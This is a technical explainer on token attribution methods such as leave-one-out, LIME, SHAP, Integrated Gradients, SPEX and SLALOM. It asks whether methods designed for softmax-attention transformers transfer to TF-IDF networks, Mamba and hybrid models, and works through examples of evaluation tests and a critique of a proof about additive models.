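# Do attribution methods built for transformers work on other sequence models, such as TF-IDF networks and Mamba?

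## Attribution scores and the sequence models they are asked to explain

An attribution method scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to one output. For language models, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's number is its attribution score. For example, a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might give "dull plot, superb acting" a 73% probability of being positive. An attribution method might then return +2.0 for "superb", +0.4 for "acting", +0.1 for "plot" and −1.5 for "dull". The sign shows which way a word moved the prediction, and the size shows how far. The scores in this made-up example add up to 1.0, which is the log odds of the prediction, or the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes, ln(0.73/0.27).

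The obvious reading of a +2.0 score for "superb" is that removing the word would lower the log odds by 2.0. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that this reading treats the classifier as an additive model, whose output is an offset plus a separate term for each token. Neural networks are seldom additive. "Superb" has a different effect in "superb acting" than in "hardly superb", so its contribution has no single correct value, and each attribution method assigns one by its own convention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They add that the scores show which inputs matter, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

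Many attribution methods were developed around the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Its attention mechanism produces a table of weights between tokens, which looks like a ready-made explanation. Other models have no such table, so whether the methods work on them depends first on how they combine tokens.

### How the models combine tokens

A transformer represents each token as a vector, its embedding. From the embedding of token $i$ an attention layer computes three further vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares queries with keys and mixes the values:

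$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The first formula is the softmax, which makes the weights $a_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to one over the sequence. The output $s_i$ is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors. Deleting a token raises the weights of the others, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens in the sequence. GPT-type models also set the weight of every later token to zero. The layer adds $s_i$ to the embedding and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network, whose output goes to the next layer. At the end, a classifier predicts from a single position, the first token in BERT and the last in GPT-2.

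A TF-IDF network works quite differently. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", a way of turning a text into one long vector with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. In its basic form the entry for word $w$ is

$$x_w = \mathrm{tf}(w)\cdot \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ the number of texts in the collection and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ the number of texts that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, a word that occurs in 100 of them gets a weight of 4.6 for each use, and a word that occurs in 9,900 of them gets 0.01. An ordinary feed-forward network then takes this vector through a few layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function.

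Word order disappears at the first step. "Good, not dull" and "dull, not good" have the same vector, so the network must give them the same output, and a method that works from the vector must give them the same scores. Two uses of "superb" in one review also share an entry, which means that a score computed from the vector belongs to the word and not to either occurrence. The hidden layers can still make the effect of one word depend on the presence of another. But there is no attention, and nothing in the network has to sum to one across the text. (Software often rescales the whole vector to unit length. In that case deleting one word slightly raises the entries of all the rest, a faint echo of what softmax does.)

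The third architecture keeps word order and drops attention. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe a model that moves through the text from left to right and carries a state, a set of numbers whose size stays the same however long the text becomes. For each coordinate of the token vectors the core computation is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

with $x_t$ the input at position $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The state starts at zero. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the new input enters, and $C_t$ how the state reaches the output. Earlier state-space models, the family to which Mamba belongs, used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every position. Mamba computes them afresh from each token. $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the token through learned linear maps. $A_t$ depends on it only through a step size $\Delta_t$, by way of $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t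 A)$ with a learned but fixed $A$. A large step clears the state in favour of the current token, and a small one leaves the state nearly as it was.

Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case the recurrence reduces to

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the token itself. A filler such as "um" can get a $g_t$ close to zero and pass without a trace.

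Gu and Dao tested this dependence on the input with a task in which the model had to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random intervals among irrelevant ones. Inside the Mamba block, a state-space layer with fixed parameters reached 56.4% accuracy, and the input-dependent version reached 99.8%. The same feature complicates attribution, because each token now both adds content to the state and affects how much earlier content survives. "Superb" might matter because it is praise or because it pushed "dull" out of the state, and a single score has to account for both effects.

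Three further parts of the Mamba block return in later sections. Before the recurrence, a short convolution blends each token with the few tokens just before it. Next comes an activation function called SiLU, which maps $x$ to $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After the recurrence, an output gate multiplies the result by a second quantity computed from the same input:

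$$z_t = y_t \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(W x_t)$$

In this formula $x_t$ stands for the input to the whole block and $W$ for a learned matrix.

Mamba and the transformer are more alike than these descriptions suggest. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, proves close mathematical connections between state-space models and variants of attention. One can also write Mamba's recurrence as a matrix of token-to-token weights, known as its hidden attention. But Mamba has no counterpart to softmax, since nothing in its equations makes a token's weights sum to one.

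The question has become practical because many recent language models combine attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size state. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified the architectures of 58 model releases. It counted no hybrids among the 6 releases from 2022–2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026, up to late September. The sample is hand-picked, and the "hybrid" category is too broad for the question here because it includes models that only alternate between short-range and long-range softmax attention. Of the eleven leading open-weight models the paper lists, five combine attention layers with fixed-size-state layers. These include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, each of which has three state-carrying layers for every attention layer.

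The state-carrying layers in those models use linear attention, a variant of attention that summarizes earlier tokens in a running state instead of storing each one. Other hybrids use Mamba itself. The 8-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H has 24 Mamba-2 layers and only four self-attention layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes Falcon-H1, which runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel within each layer and adds their outputs.

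An explanation built from Nemotron-H's attention weights would cover only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. The other 24 may do more than prepare inputs for attention, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models the linear-attention layers help determine what softmax attention retrieves.

### What a method needs from the model

Attribution methods differ in how much access they require, and this decides on which models one can run them at all.

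Some attribution methods need only the model's outputs. They change the input, typically by removing tokens, run the model again and compute scores from the differences in output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples. The procedure is the same for any architecture, and it works even when the model is available only through a commercial interface, provided the interface returns probabilities. Each explanation requires many runs of the model.

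Others need gradients, that is, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. The simplest such method, Gradient × Input, gives token $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f$ is the output and $x_i$ the token's embedding. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Any differentiable network will do, so both methods run on transformers, on Mamba and on TF-IDF networks, where $x_i$ becomes the entry for a word. They do require access to the model's weights, which owners of proprietary models rarely give. And a gradient describes a small nudge to the input, which is not the same thing as the removal of a word.

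The last group of methods depends on particular internal parts of the model. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the output, so it can't be used on models without attention matrices. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes the total score backwards, using a separate rule for each kind of layer. Someone has to derive a new rule for any kind of layer that doesn't have one. Leemann and colleagues describe the need for such adaptation as a drawback of architecture-specific methods in general.

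A method can be both model-agnostic and transformer-specific, so these labels are not equivalent to the first and last groups. A method is model-agnostic if one can run it without knowing the architecture, and transformer-specific if its formula or justification relies on softmax attention. SLALOM, the surrogate model that Leemann and colleagues propose, is both, because it needs only a model's outputs but its justification relies on a property of softmax.

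### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

The correct attribution scores for a prediction aren't known, so researchers test attribution methods by changing the input and observing the output. A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test adds tokens to an empty text in the same order, and the output should rise quickly if the scores are good.

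In this example, a model assigns the review "a truly superb film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution method ranks its words in the order "superb", "truly", "film", "a". The table shows both tests on invented outputs, first with this ranking and then with it reversed.

| Step | Deletion, highest score first | Deletion, lowest score first | Insertion, highest score first | Insertion, lowest score first |
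|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a truly film: 0.60 | truly superb film: 0.95 | superb: 0.90 | a: 0.50 |
| 2 | a film: 0.55 | truly superb: 0.94 | truly superb: 0.94 | a film: 0.55 |
| 3 | a: 0.50 | superb: 0.90 | truly superb film: 0.95 | a truly film: 0.60 |
| 4 | (empty): 0.50 | (empty): 0.50 | full review: 0.95 | full review: 0.95 |
| Average gap to 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.30 |

The bottom row is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Leemann and colleagues report. It is the average distance between the output for the full text and the output for the altered text. A good ranking makes it large for deletion and small for insertion, as in the first and third columns of results.

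*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses the area under the curve, which is the average output itself, and runs each test in both directions. Its deletion measure is the area with the least relevant tokens first minus the area with the most relevant first, which in the example is 0.8225 − 0.5375 = 0.285. Higher is better, and a random order scores about zero. The paper tracks the class's raw score before its conversion into a probability, so its numbers are on a different scale from those of Leemann and colleagues and can't be compared with them directly.

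A known weakness of both tests is that they can produce ungrammatical text. A classifier may give "A truly film" a low score because the phrase is odd, not because "superb" is missing. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine the two directions partly to limit this effect. The problem is probably milder for a TF-IDF network, which treats any smaller collection of words as a shorter review. The tests also overlap, since in the table, inserting the highest-scored words first produces the same texts, in reverse order, as deleting the lowest-scored words first.

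A larger limitation is that the areas depend only on how the scores rank the words, so multiplying every score by ten leaves them unchanged. Fidelity measures how closely an explanation predicts the size of the change in output when someone alters the input. Suppose the method above gave "superb" a score of 0.35 and "truly" a score of 0.03, each equal to the drop in probability when that word alone is removed. Added together, these scores predict a drop of 0.38 when both words are removed. The observed drop, from 0.95 to 0.55, is 0.40, so the error is 0.02. Scores ten times as large would predict a drop of 3.8, which is impossible for a probability. Leemann and colleagues measure fidelity this way, removing up to ten random tokens from a text and averaging the squared difference between the predicted and observed changes. A low error means high fidelity.

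### Three senses in which a method transfers

"Does this method work on Mamba?" can mean three things, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

An attribution method can "work" on a model in the sense that it runs. Methods that use only a model's outputs run on any model. Attention rollout needs attention weights, so it does not run on a TF-IDF network, which has none. It runs on Mamba only with a substitute for those weights, such as the hidden attention.

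"Working" can also mean that the scores pass tests on the new model, such as deletion, insertion or fidelity. A method may run on a model and still fail these tests. Gradient × Input runs on Mamba without any adjustment, but it ranked tokens worse than chance when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it to Mamba models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters that classified short medical biographies by occupation. A method may also pass one test and fail another, for example by ranking words well but having poor fidelity.

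Finally, saying that a method works on a new model can mean that the argument that justified the method still holds. Most methods are justified by a proof that the scores recover the right values under certain conditions, or by a demonstration that the method's form matches the model's. If that justification depends on softmax weights that sum to one, it doesn't apply to a model that has none. The method may still produce good scores, but then the only evidence for it is test results, which cover only the models and texts that somebody tested. An argument can also cover untested inputs, but proofs usually concern a simplified model. For instance, the analysis by Leemann and colleagues leaves out the position information that real transformers add to their embeddings, which is one reason they support it with experiments on unmodified models.

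Leemann and colleagues fitted SLALOM to a TF-IDF network that classified film reviews. The network has no softmax attention, but the method ran and did well on deletion and insertion tests. Even so, Leemann and colleagues advise caution in using SLALOM when the type of model is unknown, and suggest that model-agnostic methods may then be preferable.

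## Methods that make no use of the architecture

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic methods that need only a model's outputs. They differ in which altered texts they try and in how they combine the outputs, and these choices can even change the sign of a word's score.

### Removing words and running the model again

Leave-one-out scores each token by subtracting the model's output without that token from its output for the full text. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n+1$ runs of the model.

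Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the three-word review "Plot never dull". The table lists invented log odds of a positive review for every combination of the words.

| Words kept | Log odds |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0.0 |
| plot | 0.2 |
| never | −0.4 |
| dull | −2.0 |
| plot never | −0.2 |
| plot dull | −1.8 |
| never dull | 1.0 |
| plot never dull | 1.2 |

"Plot" adds 0.2 to the log odds whatever other words are present. "Never" and "dull" each lower the log odds on their own, but together they raise them by 1.0, which is 3.4 more than the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out gives "plot" 0.2, "never" 3.0 and "dull" 1.4. These scores add up to 4.6, although the whole review raises the log odds by only 1.2. Removing either "never" or "dull" breaks up the phrase, so leave-one-out counts the extra 3.4 twice.

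Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. Start with an empty text, add the words one at a time and note how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $f(S)$ is the output when the model sees only the words in $S$. For "never" the formula gives

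$$\tfrac13(-0.4)+\tfrac16(-0.4)+\tfrac16(3.0)+\tfrac13(3.0)=1.3$$

"Plot" gets 0.2 and "dull" −0.3, and the three values add up to 1.2. The same eight outputs therefore give "dull" a positive score under leave-one-out and a negative one under Shapley. Both scores are correct, because adding "dull" raises the output when "never" is present but lowers it on average over all orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values by showing that only these values meet three requirements. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

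LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear model to the outputs. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) set out the steps of its text version in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*:

1. Pick a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, and delete that many words at random.
2. Run the model on what is left, and repeat, by default 5,000 times.
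3. Weight each altered text by its closeness to the original. A text that has lost a fraction $t$ of its words gets the weight $\exp\bigl(-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2/2\nu^2\bigr)$, where $\nu$ is 0.25 by default.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which words are present. The coefficients are the scores.

With these defaults, unlimited samples and no regularization, the eight outputs above yield the scores in the middle column.

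| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| never | 3.00 | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| dull | 1.40 | −0.01 | −0.30 |

LIME gives "plot" a negative score, although the word raises the log odds in every combination. Nearly all the weight falls on texts with one or two words left. The only two-word text containing "never dull" is the one without "plot", so the regression associates the absence of "plot" with higher log odds. A three-word text exaggerates this distortion, but the weighting also affects scores in real texts. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the score of "came" was negative at $\nu\approx0.1$ and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose $\nu$.

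Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it covers every combination and gives each combination of $k$ words the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the fitted model to match the true output on both. LIME has no such constraint, and in the example its fitted model predicts log odds of 0.06 for the full review, while the classifier gives 1.2.

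### Following the gradient

Gradient × Input adapts a way of explaining a linear model's predictions, which is to multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* how this can fail, using the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input gets a score of zero, although it is responsible for the entire output.

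They propose Integrated Gradients as the remedy, with a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ as the path:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Computing them takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. For a text model, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates.

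Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still give different scores. For example, for $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full score of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

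Both gradient methods depend only on the function that the network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, even if their layers work differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and point out that layer-wise relevance propagation lacks it. They also argue that certain axioms single out Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but that four other sets of axioms do single out the method.

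These axioms concern functions, so they hold for Mamba models as well as transformers. They do not guarantee useful scores, as shown by Gradient × Input, whose ranking on Mamba was worse than chance. The meaning of the baseline also depends on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a zero embedding for text. In a TF-IDF network, a vector of zeros represents an empty text, and the points on the line from the baseline to the input represent texts with fractional word counts. In a transformer or a Mamba model, a zero embedding need not correspond to any word, and the line passes through inputs that did not occur in training.

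### Assumptions about removal and additivity

A removal method needs a rule for what to put in place of a missing word. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the words in $S$. Computing that would require knowing which words could plausibly fill the gaps, so in practice people use simpler rules. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes the text, which the paper describes as a design choice. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a special mask token. The Mindful Modeler blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* mentions replacing place names with other place names. This keeps the sentence plausible, but the score then compares one place with another instead of with no place.

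These rules affect the architectures differently. BERT was trained with mask tokens throughout, whereas GPT-type models and Mamba normally have none. In a TF-IDF network, deleting a word sets its entry to zero. Mardaoui and Garreau warn that if the software also rescales the vector, deleting many words can drastically change the other entries. Deleting a token from a Mamba model's input removes both its content and its effect on earlier content, so the score cannot separate the two.

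LIME's default text version deletes every occurrence of a word at once. That suits a TF-IDF network, which has a single entry for each word. In a transformer or Mamba, "good" in the first sentence and "good" in the last may affect the output differently, but LIME gives them one shared score.

The other assumption is additivity. LIME and SHAP both summarize the model near one input as

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

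with $z_i=1$ if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that the gradient methods do something very similar. They analyse eight methods, including all five described above, and find that each fits a linear model to the network around the input. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use and in what they match: the removal methods match outputs, and the gradient methods match slopes.

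Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the network is not linear, then for any linear explanation that fits well on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which it fits badly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that, without assumptions about the model, users learn nothing new about its behaviour from common explanations of single predictions. These explanations become informative once users can assume that the model is simple or robust.

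When the model is linear, with $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, leave-one-out, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline and Shapley values that set missing features to zero all return the same score, $w_ix_i$. C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds random noise to the input values instead of deleting words, also recovers the coefficients. The gradient methods recover the $w_i$ but not the offset $b$, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Han and colleagues propose such recovery as a basic test for explanation methods. Ordinary LIME passes a similar test on TF-IDF input. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that its word scores for a linear model are approximately the coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value.

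Shapley values also recover feature contributions in a wider class of models, the generalized additive models. These have the form $f(x)=b+\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, so each feature contributes through its own curve. For example, the third "superb" in a review can add less than the first. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is $f_i(x_i)$ minus the value of $f_i$ when the feature is missing. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) extends this result to models with interactions, whose Shapley values are linear combinations of the separate and joint terms. For "never" and "dull", the Shapley value of each is its own term plus half of the shared 3.4.

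Recovery matters most to people who use a model to learn about the data, and they also need the model to have learned the true relation. Leemann and colleagues tested both learning and recovery on artificial texts in which each word added a fixed amount to the log odds, such as 1.5 for "perfect". They then used Kernel SHAP to explain the models' predictions on texts that consisted of "perfect" repeated several times. For a feed-forward network with 400 hidden units per layer, each "perfect" scored roughly 1.5 at every length. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, because softmax attention can't represent an additive relation.

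Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) call the method in *VISTA* model-agnostic, and it never runs the model it is meant to explain. It computes scores from GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors, by adding up the vectors of a prompt, subtracting one word's vector and combining three measures of how the sum changed. A transformer, a Mamba model and a TF-IDF network therefore all get the same scores for the same prompt. The scores describe the prompt and cannot explain why two models answer it differently. Ahmed and colleagues report no deletion or fidelity tests and acknowledge that the method does not explicitly model interactions between tokens.

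### Running time and the length of the text

Leemann and colleagues timed the methods on a six-layer BERT-type classifier and on BLOOM, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. SHAP and LIME used 5,000 samples per explanation on the classifier and 1,000 on BLOOM. The last column gives deletion scores (AOPC, higher is better) for film reviews, averaged over small BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers.

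| Method | Seconds, BERT-type model | Seconds, BLOOM | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 11.56 | 25.04 | 0.868 |
| LIME | 3.93 | 15.73 | 0.731 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.172 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.156 |

The gradient methods are hundreds of times faster but rank words far worse. LIME's average combines very different scores across models. It scored 0.875 on BERT, close to SHAP's 0.881, but only 0.479 on GPT-2, where SHAP scored 0.859. So a method that runs unchanged on two models may work well on one and poorly on the other, even when both are transformers.

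The time for SHAP and LIME grows almost in proportion to the number of samples. SHAP took 2.35 seconds with 1,000 samples and 23.08 with 10,000. The number of samples needed depends on the length of the text. Exact Shapley values need an output for every combination of words, which means 8 runs for three words and about $10^{60}$ for 200. Averaging over random orders of the words gives an estimate with fewer runs. Each order takes about one run per word and yields one measurement per word, so 5,000 runs provide about 250 measurements per word for a 20-word text and only 10 for a 500-word text. If individual measurements vary equally in both texts, the scores for the longer one are about five times as noisy.

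Regression uses the runs more efficiently. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of the ideas behind Kernel SHAP, reports that regression gave much more accurate Shapley estimates than averaging over orders when the model was a decision tree. But a 500-word text has 501 unknown coefficients. If the model were exactly additive, slightly more than 501 suitable runs would determine them all exactly. In a real model, interactions among words also change the output from run to run, and the regression treats those changes as noise. A longer text has more pairs and groups of words that can interact.

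Mardaoui and Garreau give a number of samples that guarantees stable LIME scores. Its leading term grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies that term by 512. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer samples may well be enough. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller rule of thumb of between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ runs, where $n$ is the number of words. For a 512-word review, that is 9,216 to 36,864 runs, well above LIME's default of 5,000.

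These methods are harder to use on commercial models. Mindful Modeler estimates that Shapley values need at least a couple of hundred calls to explain one output token, so a six-token answer needs six such explanations. The post also reports that GPT-5 and Claude returned no log probabilities. Without them, one can record only whether the top answer changes, which makes the scores much coarser. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to score a prompt token by dropping the information it adds to the probability of the response, using only next-token probabilities. Any model that predicts the next token, including Mamba, produces these probabilities, but the interface has to report them.

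### Long inputs and interactions

Scoring larger pieces of text reduces the computation needed. ContextCite attributes a language model's answer to sentences in the documents the model was given. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the log odds of the original answer each time and fits a linear model to the results. It needed only 32 runs for one context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out needs one run per sentence. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This works if only a few sentences affect the answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be typical when Llama-3-8B summarized news articles or answered questions.

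ContextCite is still additive. SPEX, by contrast, looks for groups of words that act together. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for which methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" positive scores and miss that the two work as a double negative. SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words:

$$f(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

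Here $m$ marks the words that are kept, $k$ marks the words in a set, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the kept words in that set. The term for a set is therefore added if that count is even and subtracted if it is odd. There are $2^n$ sets, but Kang and colleagues observe that only a few have large coefficients $F(k)$.

To find the few large coefficients, SPEX chooses masking patterns that divide the coefficients into groups and reveal only the sum of each group. When one large coefficient dominates a group, further patterns flip its sign in a way that identifies the set of input parts it belongs to. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message sent over a noisy channel. SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences, and it reconstructed model outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each word one score. But it needs around 20,000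 model runs for an input of 100 parts.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs. Butler and colleagues noticed that when several words matter jointly, smaller groups of those words usually matter too. On average, more than 80% of the sets obtained by dropping one word from an important set were also important. Decision trees pick up such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of trees to predict the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 interaction terms were enough to keep the accuracy of the full ensemble. ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, whose accuracy levelled off as the number of runs grew.

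Butler and colleagues leave SHAP out of this comparison because its $R^2$ was below zero in the SPEX experiments. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average output, so SHAP's scores predicted the outputs worse than that guess would. Yet SHAP had the best deletion score of the four methods in the table above. Unlike a deletion test, $R^2$ depends on the size of the scores. The choice of altered inputs may also matter. The SPEX tests mask about half the words at random, while Kernel SHAP gives most weight to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty, so the "no free lunch" theorem may apply here.

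SPEX and ProxySPEX run on any model, but their efficiency depends on large interactions being few and nested. The main experiments showed both patterns in transformers such as DistilBERT and Llama, and a Mamba or hybrid model might not share them. To test this, one can mask the input in new random ways and compute $R^2$ on the results, which takes extra runs but no knowledge of the architecture. The same check would be useful for LIME and SHAP, which Leemann and colleagues tested on transformers and the TF-IDF network but not on Mamba.

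## A surrogate model built for softmax attention

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation share an additive form. Leemann and colleagues argue that this form is a poor fit for transformers because a transformer cannot represent an additive model. Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores and combines them through a softmax.

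### What happens when a word repeats

The argument concerns texts made up of one word repeated $k$ times. In an additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 and has no offset, the log odds are 1.5 for one "perfect", 3.0 for two and 4.5 for three.

A transformer without position information starts from the same embedding for every copy. All copies therefore have the same query, key and value vector $v$, and the softmax gives each of them the weight $1/k$. The attention output is

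$$s=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac1k\,v = v$$

whatever $k$ is. The rest of the network receives only this vector and the embedding of the token from which the model predicts, which is also the same for every $k$. So the output for three copies equals the output for one.

Adding attention heads doesn't help, since each head also averages identical vectors. Adding layers doesn't help either, because every position again holds the same vector after the first layer, and the argument repeats. In GPT-type models, the $i$-th token attends only to the first $i$ tokens, but its attention weights still sum to one. Leemann and colleagues extend the result to additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are additive models that are constant or depend only on the first token.

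Research on counting has found the same limit. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that attention without positional encodings or a causal mask preserves only the ratios of the tokens, so it cannot distinguish "10" from "1100". *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) argues that a standard transformer fails to learn a counting task because of the softmax.

### Whether the proof covers real transformers

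The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that transformers use to represent each token's position. It also treats BERT's start token as an ordinary word, although BERT places this token before every text and uses it to make predictions.

Leemann and colleagues concede that positional embeddings could in theory let a transformer distinguish texts of different lengths, but argue that the feed-forward block would then have to undo the softmax for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and room for 1,024 tokens, there are more than $10^{4500}$ possible texts, while the number of input-output pairs that a feed-forward block can represent grows only slightly faster than its number of weights. They conclude that networks of realistic size cannot undo the softmax for all of these texts.

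This counting argument fails because the network does not need a separate answer for each text. Apart from the offset, an additive model's output is the average weight of the words times the number of words. Softmax attention can compute the average, so the network only needs to find the number of words and multiply the two.

BERT's start token can supply the length even without positional embeddings. Suppose the start token attends equally to itself and to the $n$ words of the text. Let its own value vector be $(1, 0)$ and that of word $i$ be $(0, w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the word's additive weight. The attention output is then

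$$\left(\frac{1}{n+1},\ \frac{\sum_i w_i}{n+1}\right)$$

Dividing the second number by the first gives $\sum_i w_i$, the additive model. The feed-forward block has to approximate one division, which is the same for every text.

Several results on counting support this. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives the averaging argument and adds that a positional embedding that marks only the last position removes the limit. One of the paper's constructions requires a feed-forward block whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is a burden for long texts but far slower than exponential growth. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a GPT-type model with a start token can compute every token's position in its first layer without positional embeddings.

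In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models without positional embeddings to count tokens in sequences of ten. With a start token, models with softmax attention came close to 100% accuracy once the embedding dimension exceeded the number of tokens in the alphabet. Without a start token, they also needed a hidden layer at least as wide as that number. All sequences had the same length, so the experiment does not test whether a model learns to correct for length.

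Some newer models break the premise of the proof outright. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head in these models has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term. If the extra term is $c$ and each copy of a repeated word has the attention score $u$, the weights on the copies sum to

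$$\frac{k\,e^{u}}{c+k\,e^{u}}$$

When $c=e^u$, the total is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The attention output changes with every repetition, so the proof does not apply.

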